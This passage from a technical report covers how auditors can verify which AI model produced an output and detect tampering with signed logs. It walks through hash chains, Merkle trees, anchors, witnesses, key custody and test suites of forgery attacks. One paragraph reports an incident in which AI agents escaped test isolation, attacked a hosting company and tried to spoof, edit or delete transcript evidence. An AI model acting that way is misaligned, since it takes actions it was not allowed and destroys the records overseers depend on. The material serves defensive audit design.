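where the a(i) are the activations that feed into j, the w(i,j) are A's weights, and f is the network's fixed activation function. The server has to commit in step 2, before it knows the path. Checking single neurons at random would work badly, because two models differ little in their early layers and most such checks would pass.

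Anchuri and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *other-model soundness*. If B is the substitute, q is a request, and d and e are small numbers, it states that

```
Pr[ distance( A(q), B(q) ) > d  and  the client accepts
    B's activations as A's ]  <=  e
```

Anchuri and colleagues prove that this holds under two conditions: models with clearly different outputs must also have clearly different activations, and the test must be good at detecting that difference. Whether real models meet these conditions has to be tested. In their main language-model experiment, they compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base version on 25 short texts. The mismatch ranged from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to about 0.267 in the last. All the values were above 0.01, which they consider clearly distinguishable.

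The guarantee may not cover a lightly compressed copy of A, the money-saving substitution that is hardest to notice, because the copy's answers can be so close to A's that the distance stays below d. The definition also assumes that the server submits B's real activations, but a more determined cheat would forge activations that fit A's weights. Anchuri and colleagues tried this with an optimisation method on Llama-2-7B, and no forgery came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks.

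But a server that can deviate in any way could alter a single neuron. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting that neuron, so the client would need to check about 2,800 paths for an even chance of catching the change. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem.

They timed their method on Llama-2-7B against zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the whole calculation:

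| | zkLLM | Path check |
|---|---|---|
| time to produce the proof | 388.3 seconds | about 6 milliseconds |
| size of the proof | 183 KB | about 3.4 MB |
| time to check it | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |

The path check reveals some weights and activations to the client, which the owner of a secret model might not accept. It also works better for a client who is present when the model runs than for a later auditor. The auditor could send a challenge in September if record 41 contained the commitment, but the lender would have to keep the activations until then. The timed example produced about 50 million numbers for a text of 64 tokens, or roughly 100 MB at two bytes each.

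### The signature in a model's output probabilities

Some evidence of authorship needs no action by the provider. To choose each token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. In almost all current models, the last step but one scales the internal result, a list of d numbers, to a fixed length. All possible results therefore lie on the surface of a d-dimensional sphere. The last step stretches, shifts and rotates that sphere by fixed amounts, which turns it into an ellipse, and each model has its own. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, use this as a test of origin:

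```
scores  =  W ( g * x + b )              with length(x) = 1
test:      length( ( W⁺ scores - b ) / g )  =  1 ?
```

Here x is the scaled internal result, W, g and b are fixed parameters of the model, and W⁺ reverses W. The verifier undoes the last step to recover x and measures how far its length is from 1. Many services return log-probabilities instead of scores, but the verifier can convert them.

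Finlayson and colleagues tried the test on four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. The true source always had the smallest distance, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it in training. One generated token is enough, and the verifier needs neither the prompt nor the rest of the model.

As far as anyone knows, an attacker without the model's parameters can forge the signature only by reconstructing the ellipse from the model's outputs. That takes about d(d+3)/2 outputs, or 8.4 million for a model with d = 4,096, and computing time that grows with the sixth power of d. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the outputs would cost about $1,000 for the smallest model on sale, over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion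 parameters. By their extrapolation, which they call a rough guide, fitting the ellipse for the largest of these would take thousands of years. Forgery is impractical only because the known methods are slow and expensive, so a better algorithm could make it practical.

The ellipse works like the shared secret in an HMAC seal, because anyone who has the parameters for checking an output can also forge one that passes the check. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law that requires providers to deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party, who could settle disputes over whether a model had produced a harmful answer. A lender that rents a secret model can't forge that model's signature, but a lender that runs an open model has the parameters and can put any probabilities on the ellipse.

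The test also depends only on the final layer, so a provider that compressed every earlier layer but not the last would still produce outputs on the right ellipse. An attacker can also collect genuine probabilities from many answers and arrange them so that the most likely tokens form a new text. Finlayson and colleagues suggest checking whether each set of probabilities fits the words before it, since probabilities contain a lot of information about the preceding text.

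The main practical obstacle is that few services reveal probabilities. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that did, for a handful of models and through workarounds. Any change to the outputs also erases the signature, so a missing signature doesn't prove that another model produced them.

### Recognising a model by its answers

An auditor who can only send questions and read replies has to rely on the model's behaviour. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collects 80 replies from the service under test, four to each of 20 fixed prompts. Encoding software turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each prompt, the method measures the distance between the four replies as a group and a known model's replies, then averages the distances over all the prompts. It identifies the service's model as the known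 model with the smallest average distance.

Repeated replies matter because a service's settings can make a model hard to identify. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's replies about as much as switching to another model of the same family (0.975 against 0.943 on a scale from 0 to 1). Hu and colleagues therefore store eight sets of replies for each known model, collected at different settings, for a total of 640 replies per model.

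The method was tested on 115 open models, where guessing would be right 0.87% of the time. It named the correct model in 81.29% of tests, compared with 73.66% for the best earlier method. (The 10.36% improvement in the abstract is relative.) A classifier trained on the stored replies raised accuracy to 89.93%. Many of the 115 models are nearly identical, including 17 copies of two Pythia models that differ only in their random training seed, so telling a large model from a much cheaper one should be easier. On 86 live commercial services, accuracy without a classifier was 86.82%.

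In all these tests the true model was among the candidates. A cheating provider might use one that the auditor has never seen, and Hu and colleagues tested this separately with models left out of the stored set. They trained a filter to answer "unknown" when a match looked doubtful, and set it to accept a chosen share of the known models:

| Share of known models to accept | Unknown models taken for a known one | Known models rejected as unknown |
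|---|---|---|
| 95% | 52.17% | 3.79% |
| 90% | 35.50% | 7.29% |
| 80% | 18.25% | 15.50% |

A simple limit on distance did worse, mistaking 83.50% of the unknown models for known ones at the 95% setting. An unknown model could be matched to any of the candidates, not necessarily A, but these rates are still too high to treat a match as proof. Hu and colleagues warn that a false attribution can cause legal harm, and they ask for corroborating documents and a way to contest the result.

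A provider that recognises the test prompts can also send those to A and everything else to B. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some prompts, so that other people can repeat the test, and keeping the rest private and changing them over time. If the service matches A on the public prompts but not on the private ones, it has probably adapted to the test. The queries must also look like ordinary traffic, from varied accounts and locations. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that tests using only outputs do not reliably detect subtle substitutions.

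### Putting signatures and statistics together

A signature check on record 41 shows whether the lender's key signed this exact text with this label. The result is a yes or no that has practically no chance of error and stays the same years later. A behavioural test estimates which known model a service most resembles at the time the auditor queries it. The test needs 80 replies to chosen prompts, so it can't be run on record 41, which covers only one letter. The service may also have changed between June and September. The ellipse test can be run on a single old output, but only if someone kept the probabilities.

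Signatures and behavioural tests are more useful together. Without a signature, a lender that fails a behavioural test can claim that it never promised model A. If the lender signs A's hash in every record, it can't credibly deny having claimed to use A, and the failed test contradicts that claim. The auditor can also send the test prompts as ordinary requests, each with a fresh nonce, and keep the signed replies. Another expert can then repeat the analysis on the same replies, which the lender can't disown.

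This doesn't help much against a provider that uses B for only a small share of requests, which *API-TAIL* identifies as the hardest case to detect. If the share is 5%, only about four of the 80 replies come from B, and Hu and colleagues tested services that used one model throughout. Checks on individual answers work better. If a proof or an attestation exposes every substitution it covers, checking 59 randomly chosen answers at that share gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend attestation for regulatory decisions and behavioural tests for routine monitoring between audits. In the lender's case, a failed behavioural test would give the auditor good reason to demand the model's files or an attested rerun, but it would not be enough to conclude that record 41 is false.

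## What does a ledger held by someone else add?

Since the lender can reseal its log without leaving a trace in it, the auditor needs something the lender can't recompute, and one hash held by someone else is enough.

Suppose that on 30 June, after record 60, the lender sends h(60) and the number 60 to a trade association, which notes the date and keeps both. A deposit like this is an *anchor*. In September the lender replaces the refusal in record 41 with a request for further documents and reseals the log up to record 60. Every signature verifies, but h(60) is now different. The auditor compares it with the association's copy and learns that somebody changed the log after 30 June. The auditor can also detect a shortened log, because it would have fewer than the 60 records noted by the association.

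To get past this check, the lender would need a different log of 60 records with the same final hash. Kao (2025) proves in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that finding one is practically as hard as breaking the hash function. The proof starts from the final hash, which the two logs share. If the inputs to that hash differ, the lender has found two inputs with the same hash. If the inputs are identical, the last records match and so do the hashes before them, and the same reasoning applies one record earlier. Since the logs differ somewhere, the comparison must reach a record where two different inputs gave the same hash.

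Kao treats logs of different lengths as the same problem. Strictly, when the lengths differ, the lender could also succeed by finding a record that hashes to the chain's fixed starting value (all zeros in Kao's design). Nobody can do that with SHA-256, and the deposited number rules it out anyway.

The anchor can also help restore the original. If the applicant still has the refusal letter, the auditor can put its hash back into record 41, recompute the twenty hashes up to record 60, and compare the result with the deposited h(60). A match proves that record 41 contained the refusal on 30 June. The auditor doesn't need the private key for this, because the hashes in the seven-field format don't cover the signatures.

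### The window between deposits

An anchor protects only the records that came before it. If the lender made one deposit after record 40 and the next after record 60, it could rewrite record 41 at any time before the second deposit, which would then cover the false version. With nightly deposits, it could rewrite a day's records until that night's deposit.

Even a weekly deposit can expose a lender that rewrites a refusal after the applicant complains, and lenders usually have no reason to rewrite one sooner. It doesn't catch a lender that notices the problem and rewrites the refusal before the next deposit. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, suggests setting the interval by risk, with routine messages anchored in periodic batches and human approvals, policy exceptions and calls to outside tools anchored immediately. The lender could anchor each refusal separately as it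 is issued and everything else overnight.

To close the window entirely, the lender's software would have to hold back each letter until the outsider confirmed receiving the hash. This adds a network round trip to every answer and stops the service whenever the outsider is offline. Figuera's proposed protocol for AI agents lets a service reply at once and submit its receipt in the background, which is faster but leaves a short window.

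As Brömme notes, an anchor also gives only the latest possible date for a record. The hash existed when the outsider received it, but the lender may have written the record much earlier. The auditor needs separate evidence for the earliest date, such as the epoch identifier for 10 June. A record that contains this identifier and was anchored on 11 June must have been written on one of those two days.

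AI agents, as well as operators, may tamper with records. Brömme cites an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped the isolation of internal cybersecurity tests and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and the investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts. Anchors would have protected only the transcripts that the system had captured and anchored before the agents reached them, and would not have prevented the attack.

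### Proofs from a tree of hashes

To check record 41 against h(60), an auditor needs every record from 41 to 60. In a log of a million records, that could mean collecting hundreds of thousands of entries about other customers. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until one hash remains, the *root*. With eight records:

```
h12   = H(h1, h2)      h34   = H(h3, h4)
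h56   = H(h5, h6)      h78   = H(h7, h8)
h1234 = H(h12, h34)    h5678 = H(h56, h78)
root(8) = H(h1234, h5678)
```

The lender deposits only the root. To show that record 3 is in the log, it hands over the record and an *inclusion proof*, which consists of h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes the record to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, then with h5678, and compares the result with the deposited root. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels are enough for 1,048,576 records, so a proof for a log of a million records is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

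A *consistency proof* shows that an older log is the beginning of a newer one. Suppose the log had six records when the lender made its previous deposit:

```
root(6) = H( h1234, h56 )
root(8) = H( h1234, H(h56, h78) )
```

The lender hands over h1234, h56 and h78, and the auditor recomputes both roots from them without seeing any of the records. If the lender changed record 3 between the deposits, h1234 changed too, and no single value of h1234 can produce both roots.

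Who keeps the root matters as much as how the lender computes it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for investigating accidents in robot fleets, has a recorder sign a root at the end of each time window and chain it to the previous one. Copies of the root go to the robots' manufacturer, the software supplier, the factory, its insurer and the regulator. After an accident each of them would like to blame another, so they are unlikely to agree to rewrite the log. For a lender's root, a regulator or a consumer group would be a better keeper than a trade association funded by lenders.

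### Two versions of one log

The lender could keep two logs instead of rewriting one. The logs are identical up to record 40, and then one contains the refusal and the other contains the request for further documents. The applicant sees proofs from one log and the auditor sees proofs from the other, and each set verifies against its own log's root. This is called equivocation, or a split view.

Kao calls the theorem about final hashes "non-equivocation", but it guarantees less than the name suggests. Two different logs can't share a final hash, so the applicant and the auditor would discover the fork if they compared their final hashes, but the theorem doesn't ensure that they make the comparison.

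*NovaFabric*, a system that records and seals the runs of AI agents, traces the practical remedy through two earlier projects. Certificate Transparency, the public log of website certificates, recognised the danger and recommended that its users exchange signed roots, but left the method for later. Syta and colleagues then proposed *witnesses*, who co-sign each root before anyone accepts it. A witness works as follows:

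1. It remembers the last root it signed for this log.
2. The log's operator sends a new root with a consistency proof.
3. The witness checks that the new log extends the old one, and signs only if it does.

Once a witness has signed the root of the log that contains the refusal, the lender can't get the witness to sign the other version, because no consistency proof connects the two. The witness never sees the records, so it can't judge whether they are true.

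The number of witnesses the lender would have to corrupt depends on how many signatures the verifier requires. If the verifier requires k signatures from n witnesses, two conflicting roots need 2k signatures in total, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses, three would have to cheat if the threshold is four, but only one if it is three. This count assumes that the witnesses are independent, so five servers rented by the lender count as one witness.

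*NovaFabric* gives each customer organisation its own Merkle log, has witnesses co-sign its roots, and adds a timestamp from an outside authority. Its author, Mohsen Seyedkazemi Ardebili, labels the witnessing "experimental", like nearly everything else in the system, and doesn't include it among the parts with measured results. Ardebili says a verifier has to trust, among others, the software that captures the events, the timestamp authority, the log's operator and witnesses, and above all whoever holds the signing key, who can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

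### Blockchains, transparency logs and timestamp authorities

The lender can choose among several kinds of outsider, and each asks the auditor to trust someone different.

A *timestamp authority* takes a hash and returns a signed token containing the hash and the current time, in a format defined by the internet standard RFC 3161. The auditor has to trust the authority's clock and key. The authority publishes no list of the tokens it has issued, so on 30 June the lender could obtain tokens for both versions of its log and decide in September which version to show.

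A *public blockchain* is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The auditor has to trust that nobody controls enough of them to rewrite it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while other chains have had several. Kao objects to the unpredictable fees. Brömme warns that the order of entries can depend on fees, batching and network delays, so a blockchain doesn't reliably show which of two nearly simultaneous events came first. The records therefore still need their own numbering.

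A *transparency log* is a Merkle-tree ledger with a known operator. The IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) working group is drafting a common design. In this design, an issuer signs a statement and registers it with a transparency service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. The issuer can attach the receipt to the statement, so a verifier who already trusts the service's key can check the receipt without contacting the service. The auditor has to trust the service, or enough of its witnesses.

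| Where the lender deposits its hash | Who must be honest | Can the lender deposit two versions unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp authority | the authority | yes |
| public blockchain | enough of the network | only if the auditor doesn't know all the accounts it uses |
| transparency log | the operator, or enough witnesses | only if nobody searches the log for a second entry |
| append-only log in the lender's own company | the lender | yes |

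The last row is included because companies do buy such products. Brömme observes that a log kept in the operator's own domain may show tampering, but one must still trust the operator.

A ledger doesn't check whether its entries are true. Allen and colleagues give the example of a blockchain entry recording that model X received input Y and returned Z, which is permanent but isn't evidence that X ran. In their other example, someone uses a camera that signs its photographs to photograph an AI-generated picture on a monitor. The ledger will preserve a valid credential, because the photograph itself is genuine. A ledger does help somewhat against relabeling. If a developer publishes the hashes of its open models there, the auditor has a reference hash that the lender can't change.

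### Denying a valid signature

A valid signature on record 41 shows only that someone used the lender's private key, although in the textbook account the lender can't credibly deny signing it. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) write in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* that a signature by itself provides authenticity and integrity but not non-repudiation, because the signer can claim that the key was stolen or dispute when the signing took place.

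Birkholz and colleagues revised their individual Internet-Draft on 31 August 2026. It proposes one signed format for a whole conversation with an AI agent, including messages, tool calls and any reasoning the model reveals. The signer writes the times in the record, so the draft recommends an outside timestamp or a SCITT log for anyone who needs independent proof of those times. It requires the software to sign only at defined checkpoints or once the conversation is over, so changes made to the record before signing can't be detected.

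In this format, the signature does not cover a part of each file called the "unprotected header". SCITT receipts can safely go there because the ledger signs them itself. But the header can also hold a summary with the agent's vendor, the start time and a hash of the content. Anyone can edit this summary without a key, and the signature stays valid. Software that displays the vendor from the summary could credit a conversation to the wrong company. The signed part also includes the vendor and the model, but these are still only the signer's claims.

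After a key is stolen, Figuera's rule is to decide which signatures to keep trusting by the time at which the ledger accepted each record. Suppose a thief copies the lender's key on 10 May, and the lender discovers this and revokes the key on 20 June. A record that entered the ledger before 20 June stays valid, and one that entered later fails, whatever date it contains. The date in the record can't settle this because the thief can write any date, and rejecting everything the key ever signed would invalidate the genuine records from the spring. Figuera knows of no earlier ledger or receipt system that uses this rule.

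Forgeries that the thief registered between 10 May and 20 June still pass. They also let the lender blame the thief for record 41, which dates from June. Birkholz and colleagues want verifiers to reject records signed after the date of the theft, but usually only the key's owner can supply that date. A lender that regretted its June refusals could announce in September that someone had stolen its key in May. If revocations also go into the ledger, the auditor can at least see that the lender reported nothing until September and kept using the key all summer.

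### Who should hold the key?

The excuse that the key was stolen is less plausible when the key is hard to steal. Birkholz and colleagues describe protections ranging from ordinary separation between programs, which suits development, to hardware modules that resist physical tampering. Sharing a key among employees weakens the evidence even without a theft, because any of them could have signed.

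Splitting a signing key helps against both problems. Brömme mentions FROST, a protocol in which several parties each hold a share of the key and a set number must cooperate to sign. If the lender, its regulator and an auditing firm held one share each and any two could sign, the lender could neither reseal its log alone nor blame a signature on a single theft. Brömme adds that this works only if the participants are independent. *NovaFabric* has a similar limit, because it requires two different keys to approve certain changes but one person can hold both.

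| Who holds the key | What a valid signature shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| the operator | someone used the operator's key | the operator can sign falsehoods, reseal, or claim theft |
| a program in attested hardware | a program the auditor can inspect signed this | the program signs whatever input it receives, and the hardware may have flaws |
| an independent service | these bytes reached the service by a certain time | the service sees only what the operator sends |
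| the party that receives the output | this is what arrived | the receiver may collude, or may not bother to sign |

If the lender sends a hash to an independent notary, the notary can't know whether the assistant produced the hashed text. But if the assistant sends its letter through an outside delivery company, the company handles the letter and can sign a hash of what it delivered. The lender then can't show the auditor a milder letter without contradicting that signature. The company doesn't know which model wrote the letter, though, so its signature doesn't protect against relabeling.

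### Sello: the receiving service signs

Figuera's protocol, Sello, develops the idea of the receiving party as signer. It concerns an *owner* who sends out an AI agent that runs on someone else's computers. The agent presents an authorisation token to each service it calls, and the token contains the owner's public encryption key. When a call arrives:

1. The service checks the token's signature and carries out the request or refuses it.
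2. It writes a receipt with the type of action, a hash of the input, a hash of the output, the result and the time.
3. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key from the token.
4. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own key and submits it to a public ledger that has witnesses.

The signed token has to contain the owner's key. If the agent told the service which key to use, a hijacked agent could name an attacker's key, and the owner could not read the receipts.

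Later, the owner hashes the token and asks the ledger for all receipts filed under that hash. For each receipt, the owner checks the inclusion proof against the root the witnesses signed, looks up the service's public key, checks the signature and decrypts the contents. The agent and its operator hold none of the signing keys, so they can't forge or edit a receipt.

Figuera measured the size and speed of receipts on a laptop, with a simulated ledger inside the same program, so the times don't include communicating with a real ledger. A complete receipt takes up 467 bytes, however long the input and output are. Creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28. At the slightly slower rate measured for batches, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in 32 seconds of computing time.

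Figuera lists the attacks that Sello doesn't stop:

- *Suppression:* an agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts, and the owner can't distinguish this from an agent that did nothing.
- *Collusion:* a service can help the operator by signing a false receipt. If a real action would have involved several services, the missing receipts from the others are a warning, but not proof.
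- *Replay by the service:* a service can encrypt and sign an old event again. Owners are supposed to merge receipts that match in key, token, action, both hashes and time to the nearest second.
- *Snooping with the token:* anyone who has the token can compute its hash and find all the receipts filed under it, though not read them.
- *Loss of the owner's key:* all past receipts become unreadable.

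The service can get around the rule against replay because it writes the time. If it puts a different second into the copy, the owner will count two events. The rule also merges two real, identical calls made within the same second.

The ledger can also give an incomplete answer when an owner asks for receipts. An inclusion proof shows only that a receipt is in the ledger, so if the ledger holds twenty matching receipts and returns ten, all ten pass every check. Figuera suggests that the ledger could sign a statement that its answer is complete, that owners could download the whole ledger and search it themselves, or that services could submit receipts to several ledgers. The first version of Sello does none of these. Its adapter for Rekor, an existing public ledger for software signatures, may need extra infrastructure because Rekor doesn't index the field that contains the token's hash.

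Figuera compares Sello with seven other receipt systems and finds that the receiving service does not sign in any of those seven. That seems too strict for Signet, because Figuera describes its tool servers as signing responses with their own keys. In most of the others, the signer is on the operator's side.

The larger obstacle is adoption. Figuera writes that in 2026 no service emits Sello receipts or has a reason to. A legal mandate or a link to payment might change that. Figuera also sketches an extension in which services encrypt each receipt to a regulator as well as the owner, so the regulator could read it without the owner's help. This would be the most useful part for the lender's auditor, but nobody has built it.

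### What published hashes reveal

An outside ledger makes it harder to keep a log private. A one-word reply such as "refused" is easy to guess from its hash, and once the hash is public, anyone can test guesses against it for as long as the ledger exists. Longer texts are also at risk if most of the wording is standard. Someone who knows everything in an application except the income can try every whole number up to 200,000 in about a second.

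Cryptographers call the secret random value that prevents such guessing a *salt*:

```
unsalted:  H( "refused" )
salted:    H( salt, "refused" )      salt = 32 fresh random bytes
```

Each text needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one for a single record would expose all the others. The lender can't cheat by finding another salt that gives "approved" the same hash, since that would again take two inputs with one hash.

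Publishing only a Merkle root reveals much less than publishing every hash, but the proofs can also leak information. In the example with eight records, the proof for record 3 contains h4. If h4 were an unsalted hash of a short answer, customer 3 could work out what the assistant told customer 4.

Log entries reveal information even when their contents are perfectly hidden. Their number and timing show how busy the lender is. Kao gives every record the same size because a record's length can reveal what it holds, since a medical image takes more space than a short note. Sello's receipts openly show which service signed and which token the agent used. Birkholz and colleagues note that two people who receive the same signed record can tell from the signature that it is the same one.

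Deleting personal data from a signed record is a related problem. Slides from the IETF's 126th meeting propose carrying agent conversations in vCon, a container format for recorded conversations, and removing a single reasoning entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest. The original signature would stay valid only if it covered a hash of each entry, which is also how *aiAuthZ* can erase old messages. If the hash is salted, deleting the salt along with the entry prevents anyone from using the hash to guess what the entry contained.

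Salts also make checking harder. Without them, an auditor can find a replay by searching the log for a repeated request hash, as with records 17 and 41. With a fresh salt for each record, the two identical applications have unrelated hashes, and the auditor needs both salts and both texts to see that they match. The lender can also obstruct the audit by claiming to have lost the salt for an awkward record, leaving a hash that nobody can check. The lender could not do this if its software sent the applicant the salt with the letter.

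## What do tests of these defences show?

A defence that is sound in design can still fail if the checking program skips a step, as Veraison did with the nonce. In 2026, several researchers attacked their own records to test which attacks their software would detect. Sokolov's experiment with an emulated chip ran each case once, but the larger suites contain thousands of trials.

### Adding one defence at a time

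Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five versions of their Agent Flight Recorder, which logs what AI agents do. The first is a plain text log, and each later version adds one feature: a fixed structure for every event, a hash chain, a Merkle tree over every 100 events, and finally a record on a public blockchain of each tree's root combined with the previous one. They attacked a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the end. The table shows how many of the ten attacks each version detected.

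| Attack | Plain or structured log | Hash chain | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edit an event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| delete an event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| reorder events | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| fork the log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

No version raised a false alarm. The chain missed changes to the last event because no later event contains its hash. Its score of nine in ten depends on which positions were attacked. If Bindschaedler and colleagues had attacked every event, the chain would have caught all but one of the 10,000 edits, but it would never catch an attacker who changes only the last event, such as a lender that wants to alter a refusal it has just issued.

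The trees close this gap only for events they already cover. The test log had 10,000 events and the program seals a tree every 100, so every event was covered before the attack. In a running log, up to 99 of the newest events have no tree yet. The test edits also did not change the sealed trees, but an attacker with full control of the machine could rebuild them.

The fork test is closer to what that attacker would do. Bindschaedler and colleagues recorded a second version of the log through a separate recorder, so all its hashes and trees were consistent, as they would be in the lender's resealed log. The chain and the trees detected none of the ten forks, but a comparison with the anchored roots detected all ten. The test suite contains no replays or false model names.

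### Nine attacks on a signed decision

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) tests the Accountability Proof Block, a record of a human decision. When monitoring software halts an AI agent and can't clear the problem itself, a named person must decide whether the agent may resume. The software records the evidence, and the person adds the decision and signs both.

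Fernandez generated 200 signed records, confirmed that they all verified, and attacked each one in nine ways. Five attacks changed one item of evidence and kept the old signature. The other four presented:

- random bytes in place of the signature
- a new signature made with a key that nobody had registered
- the name of another registered person in place of the signer's
- the unaltered record, 360 seconds after its date, when the limit was 300

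The checking program rejected all 1,800 attempts. It detected the re-signed records because it looks up the named signer's public key in a register. Fernandez also put a wrong key in the register for one person, and the program rejected 1,000 of that person's genuine records. Forged records would pass if whoever planted the wrong key also signed them with it, but Fernandez didn't test that case.

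The replay result overstates the protection, because a delay of 360 seconds tests only the clock check. In a separate experiment, Fernandez submitted one record 1,000 times within the time limit. With only the clock check, the program accepted all 1,000 submissions, 999 of them falsely. When the program also kept a list of identifiers it had seen, it accepted only the first submission.

Fernandez stores these records in a chained log sealed with HMAC, and attacked that log in 500 further trials using five kinds of tampering: changing a field in a middle entry, deleting the middle entry, swapping the first two entries, replacing a seal with a random value, and forging the first seal and copying it into the second entry. The program detected every attempt. No trial cut off the end of the log, which is the one deletion a chain can't reveal, and none used the HMAC key, which the software writing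 the log must have.

The basic scheme does not cover stolen signing keys, so Fernandez also tested a version that requires several people to sign. With two signatures required, the program rejected 1,000 records with one genuine and one forged signature, and another 1,000 that counted the same person twice.

Fernandez also gives a proof that no signer can deny a decision, because nobody can make one signature valid for two decisions. The proof relies on unforgeability, which assumes an honestly generated key. Someone who registered one of the weak Ed25519 keys described earlier could make one signature valid for every decision, unless the software rejects such keys. The nine attacks don't include this one.

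### Substitutions in a scoring service

In *VRMaaS*, a provider runs a model that scores other models' answers, and returns each score with a mathematical proof that a registered model computed it. The test suite contains 13 attacks, including changed scores, substituted model weights, altered settings and replayed requests, plus one valid record as a control. The researchers ran it on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and all 42 cases gave the expected result. They then substituted the prompt's hash, the response's hash, the nonce and the policy identifier. All four go into the hash that identifies the request, so the checking program found a mismatch each time it recomputed that hash.

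*VRMaaS* also reports tests of eight kinds of attack on an ordinary proof of the same computation, using two very small models. Checking the ordinary proof exposed a changed score and a damaged proof but missed the other six attacks: substituting a different request, configuration, model commitment, verifier or order of proof steps, and reusing an old result. Each accepted proof was mathematically valid, but its statement left out the field the attacker had changed. A reduced version of *VRMaaS* that binds these fields rejected all eight attacks. This is the best evidence in any of the test suites that binding itself makes the difference, because both systems faced the same attacks.

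The proof starts after the model has converted the text into numbers, so a provider could hash one prompt and score another. None of the attacks tests this. The proof covers a rounded version of the model, which picked the same winner as the original in 93.5% to 99% of comparisons between two answers. A provider would have to tell customers that the proven score can differ from the original model's.

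### When the attacker has a key

In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) study jobs that one company's AI agent passes to another company's agent. Each company signs a hash of what its agent released, together with a pointer to the record of the agent that assigned the work. Liu and Yu compare a signed linked list, a variant with Merkle roots, and a design in which both companies sign each handover between them.

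They ran 27,000 altered chains of records through the checking program. The alterations included inserting a record with no valid parent, removing one from the middle, moving one in from another job, and revising an earlier record after later ones referred to it. The program accepted none of them. All these attacks assume that the keys are secret, so Liu and Yu also worked out what happens when they aren't:

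| Stolen key | What the attacker tries | Linked list or Merkle variant | Both companies sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| receiving company's | invent a handover from another company | accepted | rejected |
| assigning company's | change its record after the receiver has referred to it | rejected | rejected |
| one company's | rewrite all its own later records | accepted | accepted |
| both companies' | invent a handover between them | accepted | accepted |

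These results follow from the designs and are not measured rates, though Liu and Yu confirmed the first row in a working system. The third row covers the case where the lender reseals the log. A second signature protects only the links between companies, so it adds no protection when the lender's assistant never passes work to another company.

Liu and Yu had also used language models to search for attacks. Their archive of those runs lacks the prompts and the software version, so they don't treat the results as evidence about the current program. The remaining evidence comes from lists of attacks that the designers wrote themselves. An attacker who studies the program and adapts could do better than those lists.

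### What a perfect score means

Once a signature covers a field, a changed field can pass only if the attacker has broken the hash function or the signature scheme, which nobody would see in 1,800 trials or even 1,800 billion. A program that makes the right check therefore scores 100%, and one that omits it scores 0% on the attacks that only this check can catch. A score in between means that some attacks change data the check doesn't cover, such as the last event in the Flight Recorder's chain.

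AuditWeave (Nakrani, 2026) keeps an unsigned hash chain of the steps behind an AI-assisted decision. Its checking program found all 2,000 random alterations (500 each of edits, reorderings, deletions and insertions). Nakrani writes that this result follows from the chain's construction and only confirms that the software works as designed. The perfect score for deletions suggests that no trial removed the last event. Nakrani excludes attackers who recompute the whole chain.

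Repeating the same attack adds little information. Fernandez's 1,800 trials repeat nine tests, and Liu and Yu's 27,000 repeat 27 combinations of attack, design and checking mode. For each combination, Liu and Yu calculate that no acceptances in 1,000 trials puts the acceptance rate at 0.38% or less, with 95% confidence. They caution that this does not guarantee security, because the attacks come from a finite list.

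Tests also need harmless cases, because a program that flags everything would catch every attack. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) paired 120 attacked exchanges between AI agents with 120 harmless ones. Its program flagged all the attacked exchanges and none of the harmless ones. One attack was a form of relabeling, in which an agent's published description closely resembled a trusted agent's but came from a different publisher. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attacks and the rules for detecting them came from the same list of six types.

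In March, Invariant Systems (2026) reported in *Inference Receipts* that its software had detected all 1,200 tampering attempts with no false alarms. The company's summary doesn't describe the attempts. Its summary of the May version omits the figure and limits the claim to records from an honest writer. The figure therefore adds little to the other results, especially for an auditor who doubts the lender.

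### Tests that found faults

Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, learned more from a much smaller test suite. CATP records whether a local policy allowed an action by a coding agent. Each signed receipt copies the decision, the tool's name and other fields from an entry in the log. Zhou made receipts that contradicted their log entries and signed them with a valid key. Five such contradictions passed, because the program checked the signature and the log's hashes but never compared the copied fields with the entry. In the lender's case, a receipt marked "approved" could point to a log entry marked "refused".

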